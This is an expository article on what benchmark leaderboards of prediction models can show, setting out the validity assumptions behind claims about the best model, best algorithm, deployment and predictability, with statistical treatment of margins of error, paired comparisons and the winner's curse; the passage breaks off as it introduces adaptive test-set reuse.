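# What benchmark rankings of prediction models show, and the assumptions behind each conclusion

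## What a benchmark ranking is and what people conclude from it

In machine learning, a benchmark is a shared prediction problem on which researchers score competing models and rank them in public. A model is a fixed rule that turns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, into a prediction. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) observe that a new technique wins acceptance largely by beating the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark. Engineers also consult rankings when they choose a model for a product, and social scientists have set up a benchmark to find out how well anyone can predict the course of a young person's life.

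People draw four kinds of conclusion from a ranking: that one model is the best, that its learning algorithm is the best, that the model should be put to use, or that the outcome cannot be predicted very well (sometimes, that it can). Each conclusion requires assumptions beyond the scores in the ranking.

### The parts of a benchmark

Freiesleben and Zezulka list four components of a benchmark: a prediction problem, a standard dataset split into training and test parts, a measure of error, and a public leaderboard. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced in 1998, has all four in a simple form.

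The task is to identify the single digit, from zero to nine, shown in a small image. The most common version of the data has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square. Researchers may use the training images however they like, but the test images are for scoring, and a model's score is the share of them it gets wrong. The two sets are kept separate because a program that stored every training image with its label would make no mistakes on those images but might be useless on any others.

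LeCun kept an informal leaderboard on a personal website for several years. The textbook chapter *Datasets* reproduces it as it stood on 2 February 1999. A plain linear classifier had an error rate of 12.0%. A nearest-neighbour method, which labels a new image by finding the training images most like it, had 5.0%. A combination of several small neural networks, called "boosted LeNet-4", ranked first with 0.7%. The best current methods have an error rate of about 0.13%, and researchers now regard the problem as solved.

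### Where the method came from

Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles of benchmarking in 1959, in a doctoral thesis on recognizing handwritten characters, and shared his dataset with other researchers by post. The practice became the norm only in the late 1980s, through the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had paid for much of the early work on artificial intelligence and had seen many promises fail. By the mid-1980s many funders were reluctant to pay for more. In response, Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, proposed stricter evaluation and had the government's standards laboratory prepare shared recordings on which every speech recognition team would compete. Pallett (1987), in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, set the rules for an early round. About half of the recorded material was for training and the rest for testing,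 and teams were not to tune their systems by repeatedly going over the test sentences. Pallett did let them reuse the sentences to compare techniques, but conceded that reuse on that scale amounts to training on the test material. Kenneth Church recalled, in a passage reprinted in *Datasets*, that researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour.

The method spread from speech research through machine learning and then into the sciences. Biologists have run a recurring contest in predicting protein structure since 1994, and in 2024 John Jumper and Demis Hassabis received a Nobel Prize for models that had far outperformed all earlier methods in that contest. Freiesleben and Zezulka also point to prominent benchmarks in meteorology, medicine, neuroscience, materials science, law and sociology. Historians and theorists took longer to study the method.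 Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, use interviews and computational analyses to connect the rise of benchmarking with the field's later concentration on ever-larger deep learning models. Hardt (2026), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examines why the method worked at all, even though machine learning researchers freely shared test data and statisticians had always advised locking it away.

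### Score, expected error and ranking

A score is an average. Suppose the test set has $n$ cases, each with an input $x_i$ and a true answer $y_i$, and let $f$ be the model. A loss function $\ell$ assigns a penalty to each prediction. The score of the model is the average penalty over the test set:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

For MNIST the penalty is 1 for a wrong digit and 0 for a right one, so the score is the error rate, and the 0.7% at the top of the 1999 list means 70 misread images. For a temperature forecast the penalty might be the squared difference between forecast and measurement, so a forecast that is four degrees off gets sixteen times the penalty of one that is one degree off. Some benchmarks instead report accuracy or another quantity for which higher is better, which only reverses the order of the list.

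Hardly anyone cares about those particular 10,000 images. What people want to know is how the model would do on new ones, and the usual way to make this precise is the expected error, the average penalty over an unlimited supply of new cases from the same source:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(X),\, Y\big)\big]$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the input and the true answer of a case drawn at random from that source, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such cases. Nobody can compute the expected error, because nobody has all the cases. The score is an estimate of it. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) notes that this estimate is unbiased if the model was fixed without looking at the test set: over many possible test sets, the scores would average out to the expected error. Any single test set may still contain more easy or hard cases than usual.

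A benchmark score estimates a model's expected error only on new data from the same source. The digits in MNIST come from an older government collection, in which US Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and high school students wrote the test digits. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups before splitting them again. The expected error on MNIST is therefore the error on digits from that particular mixture of writers, and the same model's error on French postal codes, for example, may be different.

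A ranking orders the models by score. Ordering them by expected error instead gives what Eve and colleagues call the "oracle ranking", since only an oracle could know it. People hope that the two rankings agree. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the models are, and the gaps can be very uneven. On the 1999 list, the two worst entries are one place apart but differ by 360 misread images, while the winner misread only ten fewer images than the runners-up.

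### Models and learning algorithms

The entries on LeCun's list are named after methods, such as "K-nearest-neighbors" and "2-layer NN, 300 hidden units", but the error rates beside them came from particular models produced with those methods. This difference affects what the list can show.

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, uses two products to illustrate the difference between choosing a model and choosing a learning algorithm, a procedure that turns training data into a model. The first is a medical device that classifies blood cells. The company that makes it collects cells, has an expert label them, trains a model and builds that model into every device. It needs only the most accurate model it can find, however that model was produced. The second product is an email program that learns to filter junk mail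 by using the messages each user flags. Its maker ships a learning algorithm rather than a finished model, and the algorithm runs again on each customer's mail. The company therefore needs an algorithm that does well across many training sets, most of which do not exist yet.

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, put the distinction into symbols. Let $\hat{f}_n$ be the model that algorithm $A$ produces from a random training set of $n$ cases. The expected error of that model, $R(\hat{f}_n)$, varies with the training set. It may also vary with chance events inside the algorithm, such as the random starting values of a neural network. The expected error of the algorithm is the average over all of this:

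$$R_n(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat{f}_n)\big]$$

The two quantities can favor different algorithms. Suppose one algorithm, run on three training sets, produces models with expected errors of 14%, 18% and 22%, while a rival produces a model with 17% error every time. On these runs the rival is the better algorithm, with an average error of 17% against 18%, but the first algorithm produced the best single model. The blood-cell company would want that 14% model, while the email company would do better with the rival algorithm.

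Eve and colleagues count the whole procedure as the algorithm, including any automatic search for good settings, provided that the search uses only training data. By this definition, two teams that both use "a neural network" but tune it differently are using different algorithms. Everyday usage is looser. Luo and Barber give the example of a paper in which researchers say that logistic regression, a standard statistical method, performs well on a problem, but test only one model from one training run, which is evidence about that model rather than the algorithm.

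### Four conclusions from one leaderboard

An invented example shows how much the four conclusions differ. A group of hospitals wants to predict which patients will return within 30 days of going home. Three teams each train one model on the same past records, and the hospitals test the models on 1,000 other patients, 200 of whom returned within that time.

| Rank | Model | Learning algorithm | Wrong predictions | Error rate |
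|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ash | Neural network | 180 | 18.0% |
| 2 | Birch | Random forest | 184 | 18.4% |
| 3 | Cedar | Logistic regression | 210 | 21.0% |

Calling Ash the best model means claiming that it has the lowest expected error on patients who are not in the table. Ash beat Birch by four patients in a thousand, so Birch might have come first with a different thousand patients. Cedar is 30 patients behind Ash, so its last place looks more secure.

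A methods researcher would want to know from the same table whether neural networks are the best learning algorithm for this problem. The table contains one neural network, which one team trained once. Without a second run on other records, the researcher can't tell whether the first was lucky. The researcher's claim is usually broader still. Luo and Barber point out that people who demonstrate a new method on one real dataset are implicitly claiming that it will do better on other datasets too.

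The hospital manager plans to telephone patients who are likely to return, so the kind of mistake a model makes matters. Suppose that Ash misses 150 of the 200 returning patients and raises 30 false alarms, while Cedar misses only 60 and raises 150 false alarms. The benchmark counts every mistake equally, so it ranks Ash higher, with 180 mistakes to Cedar's 210. If a missed patient costs the hospital five times as much as a needless call, Ash's mistakes cost 780 units and Cedar's 450, so Cedar is the better choice even though it ranks last. The example is extreme, but choosing a model by its rank is common. *Datasets* describes practitioners as leaving the laborious work of choosing a model to the leaderboard, and adds that they also have to consider computing cost, fairness and whether anyone can interpret the model.

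An observer might also conclude that a patient's return is mostly a matter of chance. Since 200 of the 1,000 patients came back, a rule that always predicts "will not return" is wrong 20% of the time, and Ash, at 18%, is barely better. But this conclusion is about the lowest error that any model could reach, including models nobody has built. The existing models may do poorly because the teams had too few records, or because the records leave out something important, such as whether the patient has help at home. An average over a thousand people also doesn't show how predictable any one of them is. Ash and Birch have almost the same error rate and could still disagree about a particular patient.

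In a talk in February 2025, Freiesleben and Zezulka matched these conclusions to three real benchmarks, which serve as case studies in what follows.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. Researchers mostly use the name for the 2012 edition of a yearly competition in which models had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. People in computer vision have treated the ImageNet leaderboard as a guide to which models and learning algorithms are best at classifying images in general.

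WeatherBench is a benchmark for global weather forecasts. Developers use it to compare forecasting models, and an energy company that plans around wind and sunshine might use it to pick one.

In the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, researchers predicted six outcomes for American 15-year-olds, including school grades and material hardship at home, from a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families over 15 years. The results raise the question of whether the best score marks a limit on how well anyone could predict such outcomes.

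## The assumptions each conclusion needs

In a benchmark, the test cases are like the questions on a psychological test, and the models are like the people who answer them. In both settings, people use scores to draw conclusions about something they can't observe directly, such as a student's aptitude for statistics or a model's ability to classify images. Since the early 1900s, psychologists have debated when such conclusions are justified, a topic they call "validity". Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this work to benchmarks to list the assumptions behind each conclusion.

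### Valid tests and valid conclusions

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argues that validity belongs to a proposed interpretation or use of test scores, and that more ambitious interpretations need more support. Kane therefore rejects the common textbook definition of a valid test as one that measures what it is supposed to measure. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, gives the example of 20 questions on statistical hypothesis testing. A teacher who treats the scores as a record of what students learned in one course may only need to check that the questions match the course's aims. A teacher who reads the same scores as a sign of statistical aptitude needs much stronger evidence.

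*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defends the older idea that tests themselves are valid or invalid. It defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A test can therefore be valid even if nobody has evidence that it is. Hathcoat points out that this definition also leaves out practical questions. For example, whether a university should use an entrance test to admit students has no bearing on whether the test is valid.

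Under Borsboom's definition, ImageNet would be a valid test of image classification only if models really have an ability to classify images, differ in how much of it they have, and get their scores as a result of it. Freiesleben and Zezulka follow Kane instead, because they want to know what people may infer from scores. Kane's view suits leaderboards because people draw several conclusions from one ranking, and some may be valid when others are not. The causal question still matters, and Kane's approach can include it. Hathcoat notes that "differences in this attribute cause differences in these scores" is one of the interpretations that a researcher can propose and check.

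A medical example shows why this assumption needs checking. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes models that learned to find collapsed lungs in X-rays and did well on the benchmark, but often missed new cases. Most of the training images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, which treats the condition, and the models had learned to detect the drain. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20% on the cases that matter to doctors.

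### A schema and a procedure

Freiesleben and Zezulka express the relation between scores and conclusions in one line:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here $F$ is a set of models, $M(F)$ is their measured performance, $A$ is a set of assumptions and $I$ is the conclusion, or inference. The line means that if the measurements are right and the assumptions are true, the conclusion must be true. Anyone who doubts the conclusion therefore has to doubt a measurement or an assumption.

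The procedure for using the schema has four steps and goes back to the psychologist Samuel Messick. The hospital benchmark from the previous section, with its three models Ash, Birch and Cedar, can illustrate it.

1. Define the inference. "Ash is best" is too vague, because it leaves open for which patients and by which measure. "Ash will make fewer mistakes than Birch or Cedar on next year's patients at these hospitals" is precise enough.
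2. Specify the conditions. Together with the scores, these must guarantee the conclusion. Here they include that next year's patients resemble the test patients and that no team had seen the test patients.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition. The evidence may come from scores for subgroups, from other studies or from knowledge of the subject. A researcher might find that only four patients separate Ash from Birch, and that one hospital is about to close its heart unit.
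4. Constrain the inference to what the evidence supports. The researcher might end up with "Ash and Birch will both make fewer mistakes than Cedar, at hospitals whose mix of patients stays the same".

In practice, the last step can narrow the conclusion considerably. Freiesleben and Zezulka begin their own study of ImageNet with a claim about error rates on image classification in general and end with a claim about rankings only.

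### Five steps of inference

The paper divides the inference from scores to conclusions into five steps: generalization, extrapolation, conceptualization, predictability and decision. Its October 2025 preprint called these internal, external, content, auxiliary and consequential validity, and attached two or three conditions to each. The version accepted in August 2026 changed the names and some of the conditions.

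Generalization is the inference from a model's score on the test set to its expected error on new cases from the same source. It requires that the test data be independent of the models and contain enough cases, drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If Ash's team had tried twenty settings on the 1,000 test patients and kept the best, Ash's error rate of 18.0% would partly reflect how well that setting happened to suit those patients. If the same person appears several times, 1,000 records contain less information than the records of 1,000 different people would. Nobody can directly test whether cases are independent draws from one distribution, so Freiesleben and Zezulka treat this condition as a guideline for collecting data.

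Extrapolation uses results on one benchmark to draw conclusions about other relevant benchmarks. It assumes that performance carries over to related prediction problems and to data from other sources, and that scores on one measure are informative about scores on other relevant measures. For example, the hospitals' ranking would have to stay the same if the data came from another region, or if the period changed from 30 days to 60. The ranking already changes with the measure, since Cedar overtakes Ash when missed patients count for more.

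Conceptualization is the step from performance on benchmarks to performance on a task that people describe in words. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow from Schlangen (2021) the distinction between a task described in words, such as "language translation", and a concrete version of it, such as a set of English texts paired with German translations. This step assumes that the benchmark's prediction problem captures what is essential to the task, that its data represent the task's classes, and that its measure reflects what counts as doing the task well. Suppose the hospitals want to find patients whose recovery will go wrong. Their benchmark counts a patient who dies at home, or who goes to a different hospital, as someone who did not return. A model could predict returns perfectly and still miss these patients.

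The predictability step leads from the best score anyone has achieved to a limit on how well the outcome can be predicted at all. Let $R^*(X)$ be the Bayes error, the lowest expected error that any model could reach with inputs $X$, and let $Z$ stand for further information that nobody recorded. Extra information can't raise the lowest possible error, and no existing model can beat it, so

$$R^*(X, Z) \;\le\; R^*(X) \;\le\; \min_{f \in F} R(f)$$

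A benchmark estimates only the term on the right. To conclude that the outcome is hard to predict from the recorded inputs, a researcher must assume that the best model comes close to $R^*(X)$, which requires a diverse set of models and enough data. To conclude that the outcome is hard to predict from any inputs, the researcher must also assume that the recorded inputs leave out nothing important and that the low score does not come from the way the survey or the records define the outcome. It is much easier to show that the outcome is predictable, because a single model with a low expected error shows that people can predict it at least that well.

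Decision inference means making a practical choice based on a model's performance. The measure of error must reflect how much right and wrong predictions help or harm the people who will use the model, and the benchmark must match the conditions of use. For example, the hospitals' test records might include diagnoses that clerks enter a week after the patient has gone home. A nurse who has to decide on the first day whom to telephone would not have those diagnoses, so the score would overstate how well the model works for that nurse.

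Cizek would object to including this step in the list. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that validity theory has suffered from using one word for two incompatible concerns, what scores mean and what people may do with them. The objection has some merit. More evidence about Ash's error rate cannot settle how many needless calls a hospital should accept to avoid one emergency, because that is a question of values. Freiesleben and Zezulka's scheme can accommodate this point if users separate the conditions on decisions from the rest and support them with a different kind of reason.

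### Which conclusion needs which steps

The table shows what each of the four conclusions needs.

| Conclusion | Generalization | Extrapolation | Conceptualization | Predictability | Decision | Additional assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This model is the best | Yes | For claims beyond the benchmark | For claims about the task | No | No | None |
| This learning algorithm is the best | Yes | For claims beyond the benchmark | For claims about the task | No | No | The advantage comes from the algorithm and would recur in new training runs |
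| We should use this model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Nobody can predict this outcome well | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | For a claim about one person: the average applies to that person |

The rows on the best model, on use and on predictability follow Freiesleben and Zezulka's case studies of ImageNet, WeatherBench and the Fragile Families Challenge. The last column goes beyond their paper.

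They do mention learning algorithms. According to the preprint, the three conditions of generalization are enough to conclude that certain algorithms lead to models with lower expected error on the benchmark's own problem. This seems too generous. All three conditions concern the test data, and none concerns the training data or the chance events of training. The score of one trained model splits into three parts:

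$$\hat{R}(\hat{f}_n) = R_n(A) + \big[R(\hat{f}_n) - R_n(A)\big] + \big[\hat{R}(\hat{f}_n) - R(\hat{f}_n)\big]$$

$R_n(A)$ is the expected error of the algorithm. The first bracket is luck in training, or how much better or worse this model turned out than the algorithm's average. The second is luck in testing. A large, untouched test set makes the second bracket small but has no effect on the first. Even with unlimited test patients, the hospitals would be judging neural networks by a single training run.

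Even repeated training runs do not show why one algorithm outperforms another. Liao and colleagues discuss two methods for training programs by trial and error, TRPO and its successor, PPO. The usual implementation of PPO includes several small refinements, such as better starting values. PPO without these refinements did worse than TRPO with them, and adding the refinements helped more than switching from one method to the other. Anyone who credits the whole gain to PPO's main idea must assume that the competing methods had the same refinements and equally careful tuning.

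The step to a single case needs an assumption for a simpler reason. Expected error is an average over cases that may differ widely. Let $r(x)$ be the model's expected error on cases with inputs $x$. Then

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(X)\big]$$

and many different patterns of $r$ give the same $R(f)$. Ash's 180 mistakes in 1,000 could come from a uniform 18% risk of error. They could also come from 600 patients with a 2% risk and 400 patients with a 42% risk. A doctor who tells one of the 600 that the prediction has an 18% chance of being wrong is badly mistaken, although the benchmark score is correct.

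### Weak points of the framework

Freiesleben and Zezulka call the conditions "necessary" in their introduction, but describe them as sufficient and not necessary when they set out the framework. The schema supports the second description, because an implication guarantees the conclusion when the assumptions hold but doesn't rule it out when they fail. For example, if years of work on the same test set have made every model's score two percentage points too good, the scores give the wrong expected errors but still rank the models correctly. A critic who finds a violated condition has therefore found a gap in the argument for a conclusion, which another argument may be able to fill.

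Extrapolation has a more serious problem, because its main condition nearly repeats its conclusion. The condition is that performance is robust across related problems and data sources, and the conclusion is that the model performs as well on other relevant benchmarks. Nobody can verify the condition without running the models on at least some of those benchmarks. It is also unclear which benchmarks are relevant. The preprint describes them as the set over which "we expect models to perform robustly". Taken literally, this definition would let a defender of ImageNet exclude any benchmark on which the ranking did not hold.

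Liao and colleagues report that models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not likely to do better at classifying chest X-rays. This counts against ImageNet only if reading X-rays is part of image classification rather than a separate task. A clear description of the task would settle this, but Freiesleben and Zezulka concede that "image classification" is vague once one looks past the list of benchmarks that represent it. In *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation*, Liao, Taori and Schmidt (2022) list what makes one benchmark a better version of a task than another as an open problem. They add that researchers mostly rely on a vague sense of how similar two datasets are. Statistical measures of distance between datasets do not replace this sense, because they would not show, for instance, that moving a model from simulation to the real world is usually harder than moving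 it from one place to another.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether benchmarks that supposedly measure similar concepts agree with one another, and whether they differ from benchmarks for other concepts. It compares whole groups of benchmarks because few have ever been validated, so an established benchmark may be a poor standard for judging a new one. Psychologists faced the same problem. Hathcoat recounts that before the 1940s, testers generally called a test valid for any outcome it predicted, which raised the question of how they knew the outcome was a good measure. Comparing groups reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Benchmarks that all draw their photographs from the same websites could agree because they share a flaw, and someone still has to decide which benchmarks belong in a group.

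The schema's logic is strict, but the evidence people have only makes its assumptions more or less probable. Freiesleben and Zezulka follow Kane in treating validity as a matter of degree. Doubts add up over several steps, which is one reason ambitious conclusions so often fail. If a conclusion depends on four independent assumptions that each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 66%.

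### Other frameworks

Liao and colleagues use only two categories, which they drew from 107 surveys of evaluation problems across machine learning. "Internal" failures arise within a single benchmark, such as when a team compares its method with a poorly tuned competitor. "External" failures concern how a benchmark relates to other problems or to the broader task. This division is easier to apply, but the external category combines extrapolation, conceptualization and much of decision inference. A benchmark that misrepresents image classification and one that represents it well but ignores a hospital's costs would both count as external failures, although they need different remedies.

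Liao and colleagues make a distinction that is missing from the five steps. "Algorithm transfer" means that one algorithm's advantage over its competitors on one problem recurs on another. "Learning problem transfer" means that progress on one problem goes along with progress on another across all algorithms. An engineer who wants to adopt a particular network design needs algorithm transfer, while a research field that devotes years to one benchmark is relying on learning problem transfer. Most individual papers offer little evidence of either. In their sample of 103 machine learning papers from 2016 to 2021, more than 65% tested on three datasets or fewer.

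*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) starts with the claim someone wants to make, and distinguishes claims about a "criterion", which people can measure directly, from claims about a "construct", an abstract quality such as mathematical reasoning. Suppose an AI system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that it can also solve textbook linear algebra questions concerns a criterion, and the most important evidence is that success on one kind of problem predicts success on the other. The claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert concerns a construct and needs much more evidence. For instance, scores should agree with other measures of reasoning and should not simply track memorization.

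This approach allows a shortcut that is missing from Freiesleben and Zezulka's table of inferences, where a user has to draw a conclusion about performance on a task before reaching a decision. Salaudeen and colleagues let a user infer the outcome of interest directly from a score if the score reliably predicts it, even if nobody can define the ability that links the two. The hospital manager could test Ash and Cedar on the hospital's own recent patients and add up the costs without deciding what "predicting readmission" means in general. The shortcut is often better for practical choices, but it doesn't help assess the claim that nobody can predict an outcome well. None of the five forms of validity that Salaudeen and colleagues use corresponds to the predictability step.

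Salaudeen and colleagues want claims about constructs to be supported by a "nomological network", a map of how abstract qualities relate to one another and to things people can measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) requires such a map for benchmarks of language models' abilities, and works through an example with a theory of human cognitive abilities. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed these networks in 1955, but Hathcoat reports a fair degree of consensus that nobody in education or the social sciences has ever found one of the kind they described.

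Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), doubt that conceptualization can succeed at all for very general tasks. Their title refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, but its rooms are arbitrary and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues see the same mistake in using ImageNet to test visual understanding and GLUE, a collection of English-language tests, to test language understanding. They argue that any dataset is finite, specific and tied to a context, and that the tasks in these collections reflect what was easy to obtain rather than a theory of vision or language. They also note that DARPA's original method was for narrow, practical tasks such as speech recognition.

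A finite test set can represent an unlimited population if it is a random sample of that population, so finiteness alone can't be the problem. MNIST's 10,000 digits, for example, represent an unlimited supply of digits from the same mixture of writers. The argument works because nobody can draw a random sample from "everything there is to see", or say what such a sample would contain. It therefore counts against claims about general abilities but not against narrower ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka largely agree, and consider benchmarks best suited to specific, well-defined prediction problems. The practice that Raji and colleagues criticized is still common. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, who found that more than half either used a contested definition of the concept they were supposed to measure or didn't define it.

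### Progress without a theory of validity

Examining these assumptions may seem unnecessary, since benchmarks have worked well without it. Hardt calls the whole method one simple trick. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021) observe in *Fairness and machine learning* that researchers create datasets without a clear theoretical framework or a particular hypothesis to test. Deep learning still advanced for years with ImageNet as its main benchmark. In an invited talk, *The emerging science of benchmarks* (2024), Hardt remarked that the field has done much with benchmarks but knows little about them.

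Freiesleben and Zezulka answer that nobody can draw conclusions from scores without theory, because the validity conditions are themselves theoretical assumptions. The history of ImageNet fits this answer. When methods that won on ImageNet also worked on other images, the assumption behind extrapolation turned out to be true, even though few people had examined it. This success supports only the modest conclusion that rankings carry over to other problems, which is enough for engineers choosing between methods, since they don't need accurate error rates. It gives an energy company no reason to think that the top weather model suits its needs, or a sociologist any reason to think that a low score proves an outcome unpredictable.

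Competition on benchmarks has not always produced progress, either. Liao and colleagues report that most of the advances claimed in the years before 2021 for recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, did not hold up on closer inspection. An older method called matrix factorization outperformed all the newer methods in the comparison once researchers tuned it carefully.

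## What statistical theory says about finding the best model

In the hospital example, Ash's lead of four patients over Birch is too small to show which model is better. How large the lead would need to be depends on the number of test cases and competing models, how often the models disagree, and whether the teams had already learned anything from the test set.

### How far a score can be from the expected error

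Suppose that each test case gives a model $f$ a penalty between 0 and 1. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1963 how rarely the average of $n$ such penalties strays far from its expected value. Let $D_i$ be the penalty on case $i$ minus the expected error $R(f)$, so that $D_i$ is zero on average. A positive quantity can reach $c$ times its average at most $1/c$ of the time. Applying this rule to $e^{s(D_1+\dots+D_n)}$, for any positive number $s$, gives

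$$P\big(\hat{R}(f)-R(f)\ge\varepsilon\big)\;\le\; e^{-sn\varepsilon}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{sD_i}\big]\;\le\; e^{-sn\varepsilon+ns^2/8}$$

The product appears because the cases are independent. The last step uses Hoeffding's lemma, which caps each factor at $e^{s^2/8}$ when the penalties have a range of 1. The right-hand side is smallest at $s=4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Scores that are too low obey the same bound, so

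$$P\big(|\hat{R}(f)-R(f)|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With $k$ models, the chance that at least one score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the $k$ separate chances, or $2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin of error:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 test cases, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.0 points for 100 models and 3.0 points for a million. Adding models widens the margin slowly because it depends only on the logarithm of their number. The number of test cases matters much more, since quadrupling it halves the margin.

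If all the scores are within $\varepsilon$ of the expected errors, the top-ranked model is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the true best. With 100 models and 10,000 cases, this bound is about 4 points. Proving that the top-ranked model is the best would require a lead of more than that on the test set.

Hoeffding's bound gives a wide margin because it holds for any pattern of penalties. For a model with 80% accuracy on 10,000 cases, the margin is 1.4 points, compared with 0.8 under the usual bell-curve approximation. The winner of the 1999 MNIST list had an error rate of 0.7%. Its margin is less than 0.2 points under the approximation, but Hoeffding's bound gives a margin twice the error rate.

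### Comparing two models on the same cases

When two models are tested on the same cases, chance in the selection of those cases affects both scores. If the test has too many easy cases, both scores go up, and the difference between them changes much less.

Suppose model A gets 80% of 10,000 cases right and model B gets 79%, and that exactly one of them is right on 10% of the cases. Then A alone is right on 550 cases and B alone on 450. If the models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the gap, its typical size from chance alone, would be

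$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20+0.79\times0.21}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.57\text{ points}$$

and the one-point gap would be about 1.8 standard errors. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. A paired comparison uses the difference on each case, which is +1 on 550 cases, −1 on 450 and 0 on the rest. Its variance is about 0.10, so the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.32\text{ points}$$

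The same gap is now 3.2 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in 600 tries. The general rule is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

so pairing helps most when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same cases.

Language models add a second source of noise, because they can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the smallest difference between models that a comparison can detect on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half the problems, it is 11 points with an unpaired comparison, 8 points with a paired one, and between 2 and 4 points when pairing is combined with averaging over many answers to each problem.

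A leaderboard that gives only one score per model omits the information needed for a paired comparison. On the 1999 MNIST list, the winner misclassified 70 images and the runners-up misclassified 80. That gap is 3.2 standard errors if a runner-up misclassified the same 70 images and ten more, but only 0.8 if the two models had no errors in common. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends that developers publish the differences between pairs of models, with standard errors and correlations, alongside the scores.

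Choosing which pair to test is also a problem when there are many models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that $K$ models form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 models, and that some pairs will show large gaps by luck. The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the comparisons. If a reader compared A with each of 99 rivals it had beaten, a gap would have to reach about 3.5 standard errors to count as established, and A's lead over B would fall short.

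This correction often leaves fewer significant differences among the top entries on a leaderboard. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, compared the leading entry in a photo-quality contest with the next nine, using 8,400 cases not used to select the ten. After the correction, only two of the nine differed significantly from the leader. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

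### Why the winner's score is too high

The top score on a benchmark is too high on average, even when each model's score is right on average. Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 80% and make their mistakes independently. On 10,000 cases, each score has a standard error of 0.4 points, and the highest score will typically be about 2.5 standard errors above the truth, or about 81%. The winner will score about 80% on the next test. The effect is usually smaller on real leaderboards because similar models tend to get the same cases wrong.

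Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) call this the "winner's curse" in *SOTA or Luck?* and estimate its size on real benchmarks. They prove that among models of equal ability, the excess in the winner's score shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of test cases. For their estimate, they draw a random sample of the test cases, rank the models again on that sample, and measure how far the new winner's score exceeds its score on the full test. They average this excess over 5,000 samples and scale it down to allow for the smaller sample size. The samples are smaller than the full test so that chance gaps in the original scores matter less relative to the new sampling noise.

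On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck inflated this top score by 0.9 points. The top score on the benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. That comparison is a little harsh, because luck had also inflated the earlier leaders' scores. The ranking was just as uncertain. Each of the two leaders came first in only about 30% of the new rankings, and the test could not order a top group of 13 models.

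Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess in the winner's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Xu and colleagues checked their correction method by picking winners on one half of each test set and scoring them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The proof behind the correction treats closely matched models as exactly equal, and this check supports that simplification. A small test set can also make the choice of winner unstable, as it did in the Fragile Families Challenge.

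The winner's curse comes from sampling noise alone, so keeping the test answers secret does not remove it. The correction for it assumes that the set of models is fixed in advance, so it does not cover cases where teams use earlier scores to change their models.

### Learning the test set from a leaderboard

Adaptive reuse means building new models using earlier results on the same test set. Hoeffding's bound then no longer applies directly, because the new model depends on the cases used to test it. Blum and Hardt show how far someone could exploit this without any knowledge of the subject. On a leaderboard with 10,000 yes-or-no questions, the attack might go as follows.

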